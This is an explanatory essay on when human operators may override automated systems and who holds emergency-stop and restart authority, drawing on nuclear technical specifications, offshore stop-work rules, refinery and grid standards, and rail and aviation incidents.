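# When a human operator may override an automated system, and the limits on emergency-stop authority

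## What are approved limits, and what counts as overriding them?

Nuclear reactors, airliners, trains, chemical plants and some AI systems run inside approved limits, meaning the range of operating conditions and settings accepted by a regulator or certifier, or in a safety analysis. Automatic functions called protections keep the system inside that range or shut it down. An override is any human action that replaces or defeats what the automation is doing or commanding, such as pressing a stop button or disconnecting a safety circuit so that the machine can keep running.

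Rules about overriding exist because either the automated system or its operator can be wrong. The system may act on a faulty sensor or encounter a situation its designers never considered. An operator may misread a gauge or feel pressure to keep production going. The nuclear industry has very detailed written rules on who may override what, so a reactor is a convenient example.

### How a limit gets its number

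A boiling-water reactor heats water by nuclear fission, and the steam drives a turbine. The fuel sits in sealed metal tubes (the cladding) inside a thick steel vessel, which stands inside a containment structure. The cladding, vessel and containment structure are each a barrier between the radioactive material and the public. In a scram, the plant drives neutron-absorbing control rods into the core to stop the reaction quickly.

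The US federal rule *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, published online in the eCFR, requires every license to run a power reactor to include technical specifications derived from the plant's safety analysis. In that analysis, engineers calculate how the plant would behave if a valve suddenly closed or a pipe broke, and whether the barriers would survive. The *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives an example. If the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), that pressure becomes the limit.

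The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), a model document for one General Electric reactor type, explains that figure. Designers rated the vessel for 1250 psig, and the engineering code allows a brief rise of 10 percent above that, to 1375. The limit applies to the steam dome at the top of the vessel, but pressure is highest at the bottom of the system because of the weight of the water. The safety limit is therefore 1325, the dome pressure that corresponds to 1375 at the lowest point. Some of the piping is rated higher, at 1500 psig, but the weakest part determines the limit. Builders test the components with water at 125 percent of their design pressure before the first fuel is loaded, so the components have some strength in reserve. Above 1325, though, analysts can no longer show that the system will hold, and the NRC warns that it could fail at once.

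The automatic trip, which starts a scram, has to act before that point. In this kind of reactor, rising pressure squeezes the steam bubbles in the core, which raises the fission power and makes more steam, so the pressure rises further. Four transmitters measure the pressure, and high readings set off a scram. To choose the trip setting, analysts start at the safety limit and work down. They first find the analytical limit, the value at which the scram has to begin if the safety limit is to hold. Then they subtract an allowance for imperfect calibration, instrument drift between checks, and the harsh conditions of an accident. The result is the trip setting, which each plant calculates for itself. The NRC expects some drift, so if a technician finds the setting slightly off and resets it, the channel still counts as working. If the setting has drifted past a further limit, called the allowable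 value, the channel no longer counts as working.

Part of this margin allows for delay. In an example from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the cladding temperature can keep rising after the protection acts but before it takes effect. The setting has to be low enough that the temperature stays within the limit despite this rise.

The operating limit is below the trip setting. To calculate how high the pressure would peak in a fault, analysts assume a starting pressure slightly above normal. The NRC manual explains that the operating limit keeps the real plant within that assumed value. If a plant ran above the operating limit, a fault could push the pressure past the safety limit even with every trip set correctly, because the fault would start from a higher pressure than the analysts had assumed.

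There is also a more everyday reason for the gap. An alarm warns the crew before the plant reaches the operating limit, and they may have further room above the limit to correct the trend by hand. The IAEA says that without adequate room, the protections would act too often.

The layers also back each other up. When analysts check that the vessel would survive a sudden closure of the main steam valves, they assume that the neutron detectors trigger the scram and that relief valves keep peak pressure below the code limit, without counting on the pressure trip.

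Other industries have the same layers under different names. An airliner has maximum speeds and a maximum angle to the oncoming air, and on many modern types the flight-control computers resist a pilot's attempts to exceed them. A train has a permitted speed and a point it may not pass, and automatic brakes enforce both.

### Stopping, departing and bypassing

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, classifies overrides using the example of a car that parks itself. The driver can pause it while a group of children passes, take over the steering for a while, or change the distance at which the car turns back from an obstacle. The automation later resumes in each case, and Herrmann distinguishes these overrides from an emergency stop, which ends the process. For a hazardous plant, it is more useful to classify an act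 by its effect on the margins just described. Three acts that people often confuse affect those margins very differently.

A stop halts the system or brings it to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. In the reactor, this is the manual scram, in which the operator presses buttons to insert the control rods. Each automatic trip acts when a measured value crosses a setting, but the manual scram depends only on the position of the buttons. Inserting the rods removes the main source of heat, and analysts have thoroughly studied how the plant responds.

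After the reaction stops, fission products in the fuel keep decaying and producing heat, which can damage the core if it isn't removed. The reactor's safe state is therefore shutdown with working cooling, and the model specifications call for two shutdown-cooling subsystems even though one could be enough. Other systems, such as an airliner at cruising height, can't reach a safe state immediately.

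An emergency departure is a deliberate step outside the approved limits, taken to protect people when no step within the limits would be enough. Suppose a reactor has a leak, and the crew decide to cool the vessel faster than its approved rate to lower the pressure. Rapid cooling creates a temperature difference across the thick steel wall, and the resulting stress can make an undetected flaw grow and cause a brittle fracture. According to the NRC, the likelihood of this depends on how far the crew exceeded the limit, for how long, and the size and direction of flaws in the steel. The crew know the first two factors but cannot see the flaws. They are accepting a risk of uncertain size to reduce an immediate danger, which may be the right choice. US rules permit such steps in an emergency, under certain conditions.

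If a hot reactor leaves its pressure and temperature limits, the specifications give the crew 30 minutes to bring it back and, in a mild case, allow 72 hours for an evaluation. The evaluation is required even if every reading has returned to normal, because the stresses may have exceeded those already analyzed.

A bypass switches off or isolates a protection while the system keeps running. The reactor's designers allowed for some bypasses, and these are within the approved limits. For instance, three channels of neutron detectors feed each half of the trip system, and staff may bypass one in each half. That leaves two, so one further failure would not block a scram. Some trips may also be out of use when the hazard they guard against is small. The scram on closure of the turbine valves is not necessary below 30 percent power.

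Time limits apply beyond that allowance. The pressure trip has four channels, two in each half of the system. If one fails, the NRC gives the plant 12 hours to restore it or set it permanently to "trip". If each half has a failed channel, the limit falls to six hours. If the function can no longer cause a scram, the limit is one hour.

The danger of a bypass is easy to miss because power, pressure and temperature stay the same and the plant keeps earning money. Harm occurs only if a second fault arises while the protection is out. A stop removes the hazard and an emergency departure at least responds to one, but a bypass leaves the plant running at full power with less protection against the hazard.

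### What the analysts know and what the operator sees

The argument for holding operators to the limits is that they are based on analysis that a crew cannot redo during an emergency, such as a stress analysis of the vessel wall. The IAEA calls for a written justification for each limit and time for an independent assessment before the plant starts up. Even a temporary change, for a test on a new core, should get at least as much assessment and approval as a permanent one.

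But an analysis covers only the faults that someone thought to include. The IAEA guide describes an accident worse than the plant is designed for, in which the cladding could exceed its safety limit and release significant radioactivity. The US specifications also allow for gaps in their lists of plant conditions, with a provision for conditions that match none of those listed.

Unlike the analyst, the operator faces the actual situation, but may see only part of it. The NRC acknowledges that the quantities that damage fuel are not directly observable while a reactor runs, so the safety limit for the fuel is based on calculated conditions instead. The operator also relies on indirect indications, with less time than the analyst had and perhaps with a broken instrument.

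I would not say that either side is right in general. The nuclear rules leave that argument open but specify what to do when both kinds of knowledge are insufficient. If a US plant is in a condition that the specifications do not address, the staff have one hour to prepare and must then begin an orderly shutdown. The IAEA goes further and says that staff who do not understand the state of the plant, for whatever reason, should bring it to a safe state without delay.

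### Needless stops and missed stops

A needless stop halts the system when there is no hazard, and a missed stop is a failure to halt it when there is one. Making one error rarer tends to make the other more common, unless the decision is based on better information.

The reactor's trip logic has two halves, and a scram needs a signal from both. Each half has two channels, either of which can trip it. A single false signal therefore trips only one half, and the reactor keeps running. If a sensor fails, the other channel in that half can still trip it, so the failure does not prevent a scram.

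The neutron detectors' signal rises before the heat reaches the cladding, so a brief, harmless spike could shut the plant down. Engineers pass the signal through a filter that delays it by roughly as much as the fuel delays the heat. This lets them set the trip closer to normal operation without causing more needless scrams. The filter would be slow to catch a very fast rise in power, so a separate trip uses the unfiltered signal.

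The same trade-off arises when equipment fails. When staff set a failed pressure channel to "trip", it counts as a vote for a scram from that half of the system. The reactor will then scram in a real emergency even if another sensor fails, but a single false signal from the other half will also trigger a scram. The NRC accepts the greater chance of a needless stop to avoid a missed one.

Human operators also miss necessary stops and make needless ones. Wiring in pairs and filtering can reduce these errors in equipment, but human errors can't be reduced so neatly. On the related problem of trust in AI systems, Herrmann writes that people who trust a system more than its reliability warrants expose themselves and others to serious risk, while those who trust it less than it warrants create needless work and worsen the joint performance. The first group would probably miss necessary stops, and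 the second would probably make needless ones.

### Who holds which power

Under the reactor rules, stopping a reactor is easier than running it with a failed protection, and restarting it is harder still. The operator at the panel can scram the reactor without waiting for any measured value. The plant can keep running with a failed protection for some hours, on terms the regulator approved in advance. After an ordinary trip, the IAEA expects the plant's staff to find and correct the cause before restarting. After a breach of a safety limit, the eCFR text forbids operation until the Commission authorizes it.

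Many people may stop the system, but few may decide to keep it running, run it without a protection, or restart it. If this pattern is general, it should also appear on railways and in refineries. One place to look for it is stop-work authority, a rule that lets every worker halt a task that appears to pose imminent danger.

The argument for the pattern rests on the consequences of mistakes. A needless scram interrupts electricity generation and puts one more cycle of stress on the vessel, whereas a mistaken bypass may do no harm for years and then leave the plant unprotected in an emergency. This reasoning is persuasive for a reactor with its cooling intact. It is weaker where stopping does not lead to a safe state, and it assumes that the people authorized to press the button will press it.

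## Who may stop a system without a confirmed trigger?

A confirmed trigger is a predefined condition that someone has measured or verified and that calls for a set response. For example, a reactor trips automatically, inserting its control rods, when the pressure crosses a set limit. People often have to decide with less evidence, such as a smell of gas, two gauges that disagree, or a job that looks wrong. Laws and industry rules let some of them stop the system anyway. These rules differ in who may stop it, how much evidence they need, how much they may stop, and who may restart it.

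### Anyone who happens to be there

Any passer-by, trained or not, can stop an escalator for everyone on it by pressing a button. Staff then check the steps and restart it, usually with a key.

Passenger trains have an emergency alarm on similar terms. On older trains, pulling it applied the brakes. On many newer trains, it alerts the driver, who can talk to the passenger and delay braking until the train reaches a better place to stop. The passenger on these newer trains is in effect requesting a stop, and the driver decides when to stop and when to move off again.

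Railways can't vet members of the public before they use emergency equipment, so the law punishes misuse. British railway byelaws make it an offense to set off the equipment "without reasonable cause", with a fine of up to £1,000. Reasonable cause depends on what the person had reason to believe, so a passenger who stops a train after mistaking steam for smoke probably had it, even though the stop was needless.

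Malicious alarms are a nuisance on a busy railway, but it still makes sense to keep the alarms if missing one fire or trapped passenger is worse than many delays.

### Every worker on an offshore platform

Workers know more about the hazards than a passer-by does, but they also have more to lose by speaking up. The eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* requires each company operating oil and gas facilities in US federal waters to give all personnel, including contractors' workers, the authority to stop work or decline a task when an imminent risk or danger exists. It also makes stopping work their responsibility and requires the company to let them do so "without fear of reprisal".

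The rule defines imminent risk or danger as any condition, activity or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. A worker can therefore rely on a reasonable expectation of such harm without a measurement. Despite the word "imminent", the definition sets no limit on how soon the harm must come.

Several companies and trade groups wanted stop-work authority to cover only "imminent and significant" risks, arguing that most offshore work carries some danger, which crews manage with barriers and controls. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which wrote the rule, replied in the Federal Register (2013) that it is difficult to quantify a risk as significant. BSEE left each company to work out which activities and risks its program should cover. This is realistic, because nobody on a drill floor can calculate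 a probability before calling a stop, but it means that two companies can train their crews to different thresholds.

The power to stop work covers only the specific task or activity that creates the danger, so a deckhand who sees a dangerous crane lift can halt the lift but not the whole platform. Anyone who receives the order must comply immediately. The person in charge of the work must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way, which for a crane with a load in the air would mean setting the load down.

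Some commenters wanted stop-work programs to stay voluntary. They said workers in past offshore accidents had hesitated to stop work because they feared reprisal. BSEE answered that a mandatory program was necessary. The commenters' evidence seems to support BSEE, since a voluntary program would do little to protect workers who fear reprisal.

The protection is still fairly weak. BSEE can cite or fine the company, or begin to disqualify it from operating, but these rules contain no procedure for a punished worker to recover a job or lost pay. They rely more on reminding workers of the stop-work procedure. New workers learn it at orientation, crews review it at safety meetings, and it appears in every job safety analysis, the list of steps and hazards that a crew signs before starting a job.

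Only the holder of ultimate work authority, the person with the final say over operations on the facility, may let work resume after a stop. That person must first determine that the danger does not exist or no longer exists, and must put the decision in writing as soon as practicable. One commenter thought the immediate task supervisor would be a better judge. BSEE disagreed, because the holder of ultimate work authority is responsible for the safety of the whole facility. It also helps that this person is less likely to be running the job the worker stopped.

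BSEE allows only one holder at a time and wants that person on site. It refused to make an exception even for normally uncrewed platforms that workers visit only for the day.

### Divided command on the Deepwater Horizon

The rule on ultimate work authority came after a disaster in which command was unclear. On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was working on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when gas from the well reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its drilling crew.

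On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, the offshore installation manager was in charge during work on a well, and the ship's master took over when the rig was moving or in an emergency. The US Coast Guard reported in 2011 that the master did not take over immediately after the explosions. He asked the installation manager for permission to activate the emergency disconnect, which should have sealed the well and released the rig from it. The Coast Guard concluded that confusion over who was in charge may have affected the decision to disconnect. A quicker order might not have saved the rig, though, because the explosions had probably already damaged the cables to the equipment on the seabed.

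The earlier decision to accept a pressure test result probably mattered more. Hours before the blowout, the crew lowered the pressure in the well and watched for inflow to check whether the cement was holding back the oil and gas. Pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it rose to 1,400 psi. Transocean's crew and BP's representatives discussed the reading, repeated the test on a different line, saw no flow there and accepted the result.

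The presidential commission on the spill found in 2011 that neither company had internal procedures for running or interpreting this test. Nobody had defined which reading called for a stop, so the crew had no confirmed trigger. Both companies had stop-work policies, but the crew carried on despite a reading they could not properly explain.

After the disaster, the government made safety management programs compulsory offshore, and in 2013 BSEE added stop-work and ultimate work authority to them. Under the eCFR text, companies must make sure that everyone knows who is in charge, including when the responsibility passes to someone else. In an emergency, the holder of ultimate work authority may take whatever action they judge most effective, so they would not need a colleague's permission to disconnect.

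BSEE's first draft did not cover a rig attached to a platform or working close to one. Commenters pointed out the gap. According to the Federal Register, the final rule requires one person to hold authority over the combined operation.

A badly timed handover is still possible, because authority may pass from one person to another and companies must take account of separate Coast Guard rules when they choose who is in charge. The rule is also less helpful to a crew puzzled by a pressure reading. Stop-work authority depends on someone recognizing a danger, and the people on the Deepwater Horizon had persuaded themselves that there was none.

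### California refineries

A refinery unit is harder to stop than a crane lift, and California divides the power to stop one accordingly. The state's rule, which the California Department of Industrial Relations publishes, covers processes within petroleum refineries. CalChamber's *Oil Refineries Focus of New Process Safety Management Regulation* (2017), a guide for employers, cites the release and fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery on August 6, 2012, as background. A corroded pipe was leaking, and staff kept the unit running while they looked for the source. The pipe then ruptured. A cloud of vapor engulfed 19 workers, who all escaped before or soon after it caught fire. About 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment.

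Under the rule's stop-work paragraph, § 5189.1(q)(5), any employee or contractor's worker may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. They may also recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut it down, partly or completely, because of a process safety hazard. Only the qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown.

This is narrower than the offshore rule, with good reason. Shutting down a unit full of hot, flammable liquid requires steps in the right order, and a pipefitter may not know what closing one valve will do to the equipment upstream. The operator does know, and can act on the same loose standard of evidence, which requires a hazard rather than a measured value. In a case like Richmond, the people beside the leak could urge a shutdown, and the operator could order one without waiting for a manager.

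The paragraph is weakest when the operator rejects a worker's recommendation, because the worker can then refuse to go near the leak but can't stop the unit. It also names nobody to approve a restart, so that decision is left to the refinery's own start-up procedures.

The state may change parts of the rule. *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, a notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations, describes the standards board's proposed amendments, including changes to how employers let employees take part in safety work. Comments closed on January 15, 2026, and by July the department still listed no effective date.

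### Refusing one's own work

Workers in most other US private workplaces have a smaller right. *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), a Supreme Court case, arose at an Ohio appliance factory where a wire-mesh screen hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch falling parts. Maintenance workers had to step onto the screen, and in June 1974 one fell through it and died. Less than two weeks later, a foreman ordered two others to work on the screen. When they refused, he sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company put written reprimands in their files.

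The Court unanimously upheld a Labor Department regulation that protects such refusals. To be protected, the worker must reasonably fear death or serious injury and reasonably believe there is no less drastic option. There must be too little time to have the danger removed through normal channels, such as a government inspection. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to correct the danger first.

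This test is strict for such a limited power. The Court noted that workers cannot order the employer to fix the hazard or clear other people out of the area. The regulation also does not require employers to pay workers for work they refuse. When a worker refuses, the rest of the factory keeps running, so nothing has to be restarted.

The worker also risks being disciplined or dismissed if a court later finds the refusal unreasonable or in bad faith. Offshore workers have to be reasonable too, but their employer must set up the stop-work procedure in advance and train them to use it. A factory worker may learn whether a refusal was reasonable only after years of litigation. The two men at Whirlpool refused in 1974, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1980.

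### Reactor operators who do not understand the plant

Only licensed operators can operate a nuclear reactor, according to the NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*. To stay active, they must pass a requalification examination every year and work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who does not meet these requirements must spend at least 40 hours on shift under an active operator's instruction, including a complete tour of the plant.

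These highly qualified people need the least evidence to stop a system. The IAEA advises making the plant safe when staff do not understand its condition, cannot tell whether it is within its approved limits, or see it behave in a way they did not predict. The IAEA wants the plant's limits to include a general statement to this effect, so a crew that shuts down because it is confused is following the limits.

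Uncertainty is therefore enough reason for a reactor crew to shut down the plant, whereas an offshore worker needs a reason to think that a task is dangerous before stopping it. The IAEA's *Conduct of Operations at Nuclear Power Plants* applies similar reasoning to alarms, which staff should treat as valid until other indications prove them false. Under that rule, an unexplained pressure of 1,400 psi would have been enough to stop the job on a drilling rig.

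Such a low threshold suits a reactor better than many other systems, because a needless scram with the cooling intact causes little more than lost electricity and some wear.

The IAEA guidance is less clear about who in the control room decides whether to stop the reactor. The shift supervisor should have the authority to resolve any problem that might affect safe operation, and takes on the plant manager's responsibilities outside normal working hours. Control room operators should trip the reactor if the automatic trip fails, or in other cases the operating procedures specify. They should tell the supervisor if they are uncertain about the state of the plant.

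On a strict reading of the guide, a confused operator reports to the supervisor, who orders the shutdown. But the guide also lists "stop when unsure" among its tools for preventing human error, and a plant's procedures could include confusion as a reason for a manual trip. Plants should state in writing whether a confused operator may shut down without permission, because an operator who thinks permission is necessary will probably wait for it. The IAEA's guides are recommendations, so the operator's authority depends on national rules and the plant's procedures.

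The guide is much stricter about restarting after a trip. The plant must find the cause and have someone other than the shift supervisor verify that the plant is safe. A senior operations manager, a shift safety engineer or a shift technical adviser should do this with the supervisor's help. According to the NRC manual, the adviser's post in US plants originated with the Three Mile Island accident, after which the NRC required plants to have someone on hand to advise the crew in abnormal conditions.

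The IAEA adds that the supervisor should never be authorized to restart after a trip without this verification. A supervisor who can shut the reactor down because of a doubt therefore still needs verification to restart it, however confident they are. This makes sense because a supervisor who misunderstood the plant before the trip may still misunderstand it afterwards, and the plant loses money every hour it stays shut down.

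### Grid operators who may cut off customers

An electricity grid has to match supply and demand continuously. If a heavily loaded line fails, its current shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn. An operator can sometimes break this chain through load shedding, which stops part of the system by deliberately disconnecting customers so that the rest can keep running.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory standards for operating the power grid. Its transmission operations standard, TOP-001, requires a transmission operator to maintain the reliability of its area by acting itself or instructing others. Power plants and local distribution companies must carry out those instructions unless they physically can't or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. Another standard, EOP-011, requires emergency plans that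 include manual load shedding fast enough to deal with the emergency. Control-desk operators must hold NERC certification.

An operator may cut power to homes and businesses without customers' consent and before a line fails. Operators usually have measurements and computer estimates of how close each line is to its limit, but they can't be certain that the next failure will come. They must weigh that risk against the certain harm of cutting the power.

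The blackout of August 14, 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows the danger of waiting. The two governments' joint task force concluded that shedding about 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before a key line failed could have prevented the wider collapse. It also recommended protecting operators who shed load under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation. Operators with the legal authority to black out part of a city are unlikely to use it if they expect to be fired or sued afterward, when nobody can see the disaster they prevented.

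The transmission operator has the power to disconnect customers. Once the grid is stable, the operator normally also decides when the grid can carry them again.

### How the grants compare

| Who may act | Evidence needed | What they may stop | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone at an escalator or on a train | Reasonable cause | The escalator, or the train (often through its driver) | Staff or driver |
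| Any worker offshore | Reasonable expectation of death or serious harm | The dangerous task | Holder of ultimate work authority |
| Qualified refinery operator in California, on anyone's recommendation or alone | A process safety hazard | Part or all of a unit | Not named in the stop-work paragraph |
| Most US private-sector employees | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury, with no milder option | Their own work | No restart needed |
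| Reactor shift staff | Not understanding the plant | The reactor | Plant staff, after independent verification |
| Certified grid operator | Judgment that the grid's reliability requires it | Supply to some customers | Normally the same operator |

All these people may act before anyone has confirmed the hazard, and none of them has to prove afterwards that it was real. Where the rules set a test, it is based on what the person could reasonably believe at the time. Proof would be hard to provide because a successful stop often prevents the accident that would have shown the hazard was real. If a deckhand halts a bad lift, the load never falls, and a skeptical manager can claim that it wouldn't have fallen anyway.

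The threshold for stopping a system depends mostly on what a needless stop does to other people, not simply on the operator's expertise. Reactor operators and grid operators are both highly trained, yet a reactor crew may stop out of confusion alone, while a grid operator needs a strong reason to black out a neighborhood. The Whirlpool test fits this explanation badly because it requires a lot of evidence for a refusal that stops very little. That test probably has more to do with employers' control over work than with safety.

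The offshore rule closely follows the pattern in the reactor rules, where many people may stop a system and few may restart it. California's refineries follow it only in part, because many people may recommend a shutdown but few may order one. The grid does not follow it at all. Requiring separate approval before reconnecting customers would protect against a hasty restart, but it would also prolong outages for people who depend on electricity for heating or medical equipment.

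## When is stopping itself dangerous, and how do the rules allow for that?

A grid operator who cuts off customers harms them even when the decision is right. In some other systems, stopping creates a new physical hazard. A halted train blocks the next one, and a chemical reactor can release its contents hours after shutdown.

Rules can't eliminate the hazards of stopping. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of stopping powers, Perez (2026) notes that physics determines how long a train takes to brake. Regulators can only set speeds, spacing and brake standards so that the train can stop in time.

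### Factory machines and escalators

The international standard ISO 13850 defines the emergency-stop function for machinery, usually triggered by a red button on a yellow background. As Perez quotes the standard, the function is "initiated by a single human action" and "shall override all other functions". A worker doesn't have to confirm the command, and the machine's program can't block it. However, the stop must not disable equipment for freeing a trapped person. Resetting the button must not restart the machine, which needs a separate start command.

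Another standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. This suits a small belt conveyor, because friction halts the belt almost as soon as the motor loses power. A large lathe turning a heavy piece of metal would keep spinning for some time without power, so it needs a category 1 stop, in which the motor brakes the lathe before the power goes off. In a category 2 stop, the machine stops under control and the power stays on. This suits a robot arm that has to hold a part still while a worker inspects it. However, a fault could make a powered arm move again, so ISO 13850 does not accept category 2 as an emergency stop.

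The designer chooses between stop categories 0 and 1 before anyone uses the machine. The worker at the button doesn't need to know how the lathe brakes, so a factory can safely let everyone press the button.

Even a machine as simple as an escalator can hurt people by stopping, because an abrupt halt may throw riders forward. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" for routine halts, which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches, while the emergency button stopped them at once. The authority at first avoided drawing attention to the buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Needless stops were a real hazard, but the authority probably gave them too much weight, since most falls are less serious than being trapped in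 the machinery.

### Chemical plants

Many industrial reactions give off heat. While the plant is running, coolant carries the heat away and a stirrer spreads it evenly. If someone cuts the power to everything, the cooling and stirring stop but the reaction may continue. The mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and produces more heat. This runaway reaction can raise the pressure until the vessel vents or bursts.

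An accident near Seveso in northern Italy followed a halt of this kind. On Saturday, July 10, 1976, workers at a chemical plant interrupted a batch for the weekend, turned off the stirrer and left the hot mixture in the reactor. The usual explanation is that hot metal near the top of the vessel heated the surface of the unstirred mixture, starting a slow reaction there that then accelerated out of control. More than six hours after the halt, a safety disk burst and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound, over nearby towns. Perez traces the European Union's current law on major industrial accidents to this release.

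A sequenced shutdown handles hazards in an order that suits the process. In a reactor with a continuous feed, operators would first stop adding raw material, which limits how much more heat the reaction can produce. They would keep the coolant and stirrer running while the material already inside reacted or cooled. They could then lower the pressure, perhaps by burning off gas in a flare, and finally close off the vessel and flush it with nitrogen.

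Engineers work out the shutdown sequence in advance and build much of it into an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves, which acts at set limits, as a nuclear reactor's trips do. Perez describes a common design in which a loss of power or signal also brings the plant to its safe state. For instance, one spring might push the fuel valve shut while another pushes the cooling-water valve open. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection if the automatic system fails.

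The automatic system has its own weaknesses because it runs on software. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers built it to reprogram the controllers responsible for a safe shutdown, but it accidentally sent those controllers into their safe state, which shut the plant down and exposed the malware.

The law allows for the need to shut down in sequence. The US federal rule on process safety assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", who must carry it out in a safe and timely manner. A court order to halt work could cause the accident it was meant to prevent if it sent everyone home at once. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a federal court that halts work because of an imminent danger may not exclude the people needed to stop operations "in a safe and orderly manner".

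Managers may use the difficulty of shutting down as an excuse to keep running. Staff at Chevron's Richmond refinery kept a leaking unit running until the pipe ruptured. Because an orderly shutdown takes time, there is good reason to start it early.

Perez sees a similar problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. When someone halts an agent, the tasks it has scheduled and the instructions it has sent to other services may continue. Stopping the agent cleanly requires ending each of these as well.

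### Trains in tunnels

In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the rear guard of a train that stopped on the line to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, or to a signal box if he reached one sooner. He then had to clip small explosive charges to the rail, which the wheels of an approaching train would set off. A driver who heard the explosion had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal. The 1933 rule book kept the same distances.

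Modern signals detect a stationary train and hold back the ones behind it, so a collision is much less likely. A tunnel is still a bad place to deal with a fire or a sick passenger. On the deep London Underground lines, people who leave a train in a tunnel may have to pass between the cars and the tunnel wall, close to a live rail. The alarm on these trains is based on the principle that staff can best deal with an emergency in a station, according to *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch.

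If any part of the train is at a platform, pulling the alarm handle applies the emergency brake. Elsewhere, it only alerts the driver, and the train continues to the next station.

This arrangement makes sense for a train between stations, but in the two best-known London incidents the trains were just leaving a station. Both times the alarm did apply the brakes, and the train stopped partly in the tunnel.

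At Holland Park on August 25, 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled part of a busy Central line train with smoke. A passenger pulled the alarm seconds after the train moved off, and the train stopped after about five meters with the front of the first car in the tunnel. When the driver asked over the intercom what was wrong, passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they said "fight". He left the cab to investigate without making an announcement to the whole train.

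The driver kept the doors shut because the rules required him to investigate first and then make sure no door opened in the tunnel. Passengers could not see what he was doing. After about 100 seconds, the first passenger climbed out between two cars, and about 13 people, including children, left that way or by forcing a door. A member of staff opened one set of doors from the platform after about three minutes, and the driver opened the rest a minute later. Nobody reported an injury.

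RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) describes a very similar incident at that station on May 5, 2023. Smoke entered a Northern line train, probably because debris heated up on its braking equipment. An alarm stopped the train with two of its six cars in the tunnel. The driver could not open the doors beside the platform without also opening doors in the tunnel. He tried to reach the controller, who was busy with another incident, and told the train's roughly 500 passengers nothing for about four and a half minutes. Around 100 of them got out through the ends of the cars or through windows that they or people on the platform broke. A few reported minor injuries.

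A station assistant was on the platform within about a minute and could have opened the doors from outside. The rule book allowed staff to do this in an emergency without waiting for an instruction, but it didn't define an emergency, and RAIB found no evidence that the assistant knew of the provision. The assistant kept radioing the station manager for permission, but the manager was closing the station entrance and never heard a full request. The control center eventually gave the instruction after the driver reported that people were climbing out of the windows.

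Perez argues that the stop mechanism worked in both incidents and that the arrangements around it failed. That seems right. A passenger could stop the train, but nobody had clear authority to get people off it quickly. If the alarm had let the train run on, the train would have avoided the awkward position at the platform, but it would have carried frightened passengers into a tunnel with what looked like a fire.

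After the Holland Park incident, London Underground added a training exercise in which a suspected fire led passengers to leave a train. In a letter from the rail regulator, Eyles (2015, *RAIB Report*) recorded all six of the investigators' recommendations as implemented. London Underground dropped the exercise in 2016, before the Clapham Common driver began his training. The second investigation produced three more recommendations. In another letter from the regulator, in April 2025, Stewart (2025, *RAIB Report*) still listed two of them as open, including one on procedures and training for unusual events.

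### Aircraft on the runway

An aircraft accelerating for take-off can stop safely only while enough runway remains. Before each flight, the crew works out a decision speed called V1 from the aircraft's weight, the runway, the wind and the temperature. US aviation rules define V1 as the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop, such as braking or reducing thrust, and still stop within the calculated distance. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine and still take off safely within the calculated take-off distance.

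The pilot must decide slightly before V1 whether to stop, because the first action to stop has to come by V1. At 150 knots an airliner covers about 250 feet every second, so even a short hesitation uses up a lot of runway. Stopping also gets much harder as speed rises, because an aircraft's kinetic energy increases with the square of its speed. At 150 knots it has about three and a half times as much energy to lose as at 80 knots.

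Airline procedures narrow the grounds for rejecting a take-off as the aircraft speeds up. On Boeing aircraft, the dividing line is usually 80 knots. Below it, the captain may stop for a wide range of problems, including a burst tire, an odd noise or a warning light. Between 80 knots and V1, the captain may stop only for a fire, an engine failure, a warning of dangerous wind, or a belief that the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly. Airbus uses a similar scheme with the line at 100 knots. After V1, the crew should continue unless the aircraft can't fly.

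A burst tire shows why the list changes with speed. An aircraft can stop easily at 60 knots, but at 130 knots it needs full braking, and the damaged wheel may brake poorly. The aircraft can still fly normally with a burst tire and land later on a longer runway with emergency crews waiting.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Takeoff Safety Training Aid*, from the early 1990s, estimated that crews reject about one take-off in 3,000. About three-quarters of those stops begin at 80 knots or less, and only about 2 percent begin above 120 knots. The training aid also counted 74 cases between 1959 and 1990 in which a jet ran off the end of the runway after a rejected take-off. In more than half of the 74 cases, the crew started to stop after V1, and only about a quarter of the 74 involved any loss of engine thrust. The training aid judged that crews could have avoided about 80 percent of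 the overruns by following good practice.

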